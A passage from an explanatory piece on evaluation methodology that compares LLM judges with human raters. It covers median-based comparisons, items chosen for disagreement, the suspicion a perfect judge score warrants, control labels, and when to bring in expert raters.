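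This comparison is unfair to people because a median is steadier than one person's scores. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, alpha rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference from GPT-4 wasn't statistically significant.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* also compares the judge's correlation with a human consensus to the average correlation between pairs of raters. It calls human agreement the practical ceiling for a judge. If He and colleagues are right, a judge could exceed that ceiling without being better than a person.

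A second problem with choosing items because people disagreed about them is that those people will show low agreement on them, which makes any outsider look good. On disputed summaries of computer code, He and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo had a large apparent lead over the human raters. They then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and let the other two determine which summaries were disputed. That person's lead was 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4 Turbo on the same summaries.

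The best judge from each of the three original studies scored below the comparable human standard overall, although the difference wasn't significant for the code readability set. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. Software documentation is very different from news narratives, but the statistical problems would be the same. Human disagreement is therefore a reason to report results separately for clear and disputed pairs, as He and colleagues recommend, rather than to rely on the judge.

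Disagreement among careful raters also makes a judge's perfect score more suspicious. If people split on a dozen of the 40 pairs, those pairs are probably borderline, and a judge applying a similar standard should reject some of them. In Jung and colleagues' study, 85.2% of the annotators' answers about the model's events were "yes". A rater who accepted pairs at that rate would accept 40 independent pairs in a row only about 0.2% of the time:

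$$0.852^{40} \approx 0.002$$

The two tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide. But if the judge accepts every pair when people are divided, that suggests its standard is much lower than theirs. The comparison doesn't show which of the disputed pairs match.

Human raters can also share the judge's framing by filling in a vague label from what they remember of the news. To limit this, Trainin and Abend told their annotators not to assume anything that wasn't in the documents. They also had GPT-4 make some good topics vague so that the annotators would have bad examples to reject, since current models rarely write topics that people can't interpret. "Sadness", for instance, is a poor topic for survivors' testimonies because it could refer to almost any part of them. The invented team could add a few labels like "People are losing faith in public services" and check that its raters reject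 them under the strict criterion.

### When to use experts

General readers are well suited to judge whether a label, as written, identifies the event in the description. They may do this better than specialists, who know enough to guess what a vague label was supposed to mean.

Expert raters are needed when the answer depends on facts that the two texts don't explain. Suppose "the water company" is at fault in the label, but only a contractor appears in the description. An ordinary reader can't tell whether the contractor was working for that company, but someone who follows the local water industry might know. It could also take a specialist to recognise that a slogan in a label belongs to one protest movement and not its rival.

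The team could send experts only those of the 40 pairs on which the first raters disagreed or answered "cannot tell", along with some clear pairs and controls so that the experts can't assume every case is disputed. Like the first raters, the experts shouldn't know the verdicts or the hoped-for result. The team should report their answers beside the original ones, because if only an expert can match a pair, its label may be correct but unclear to most readers.
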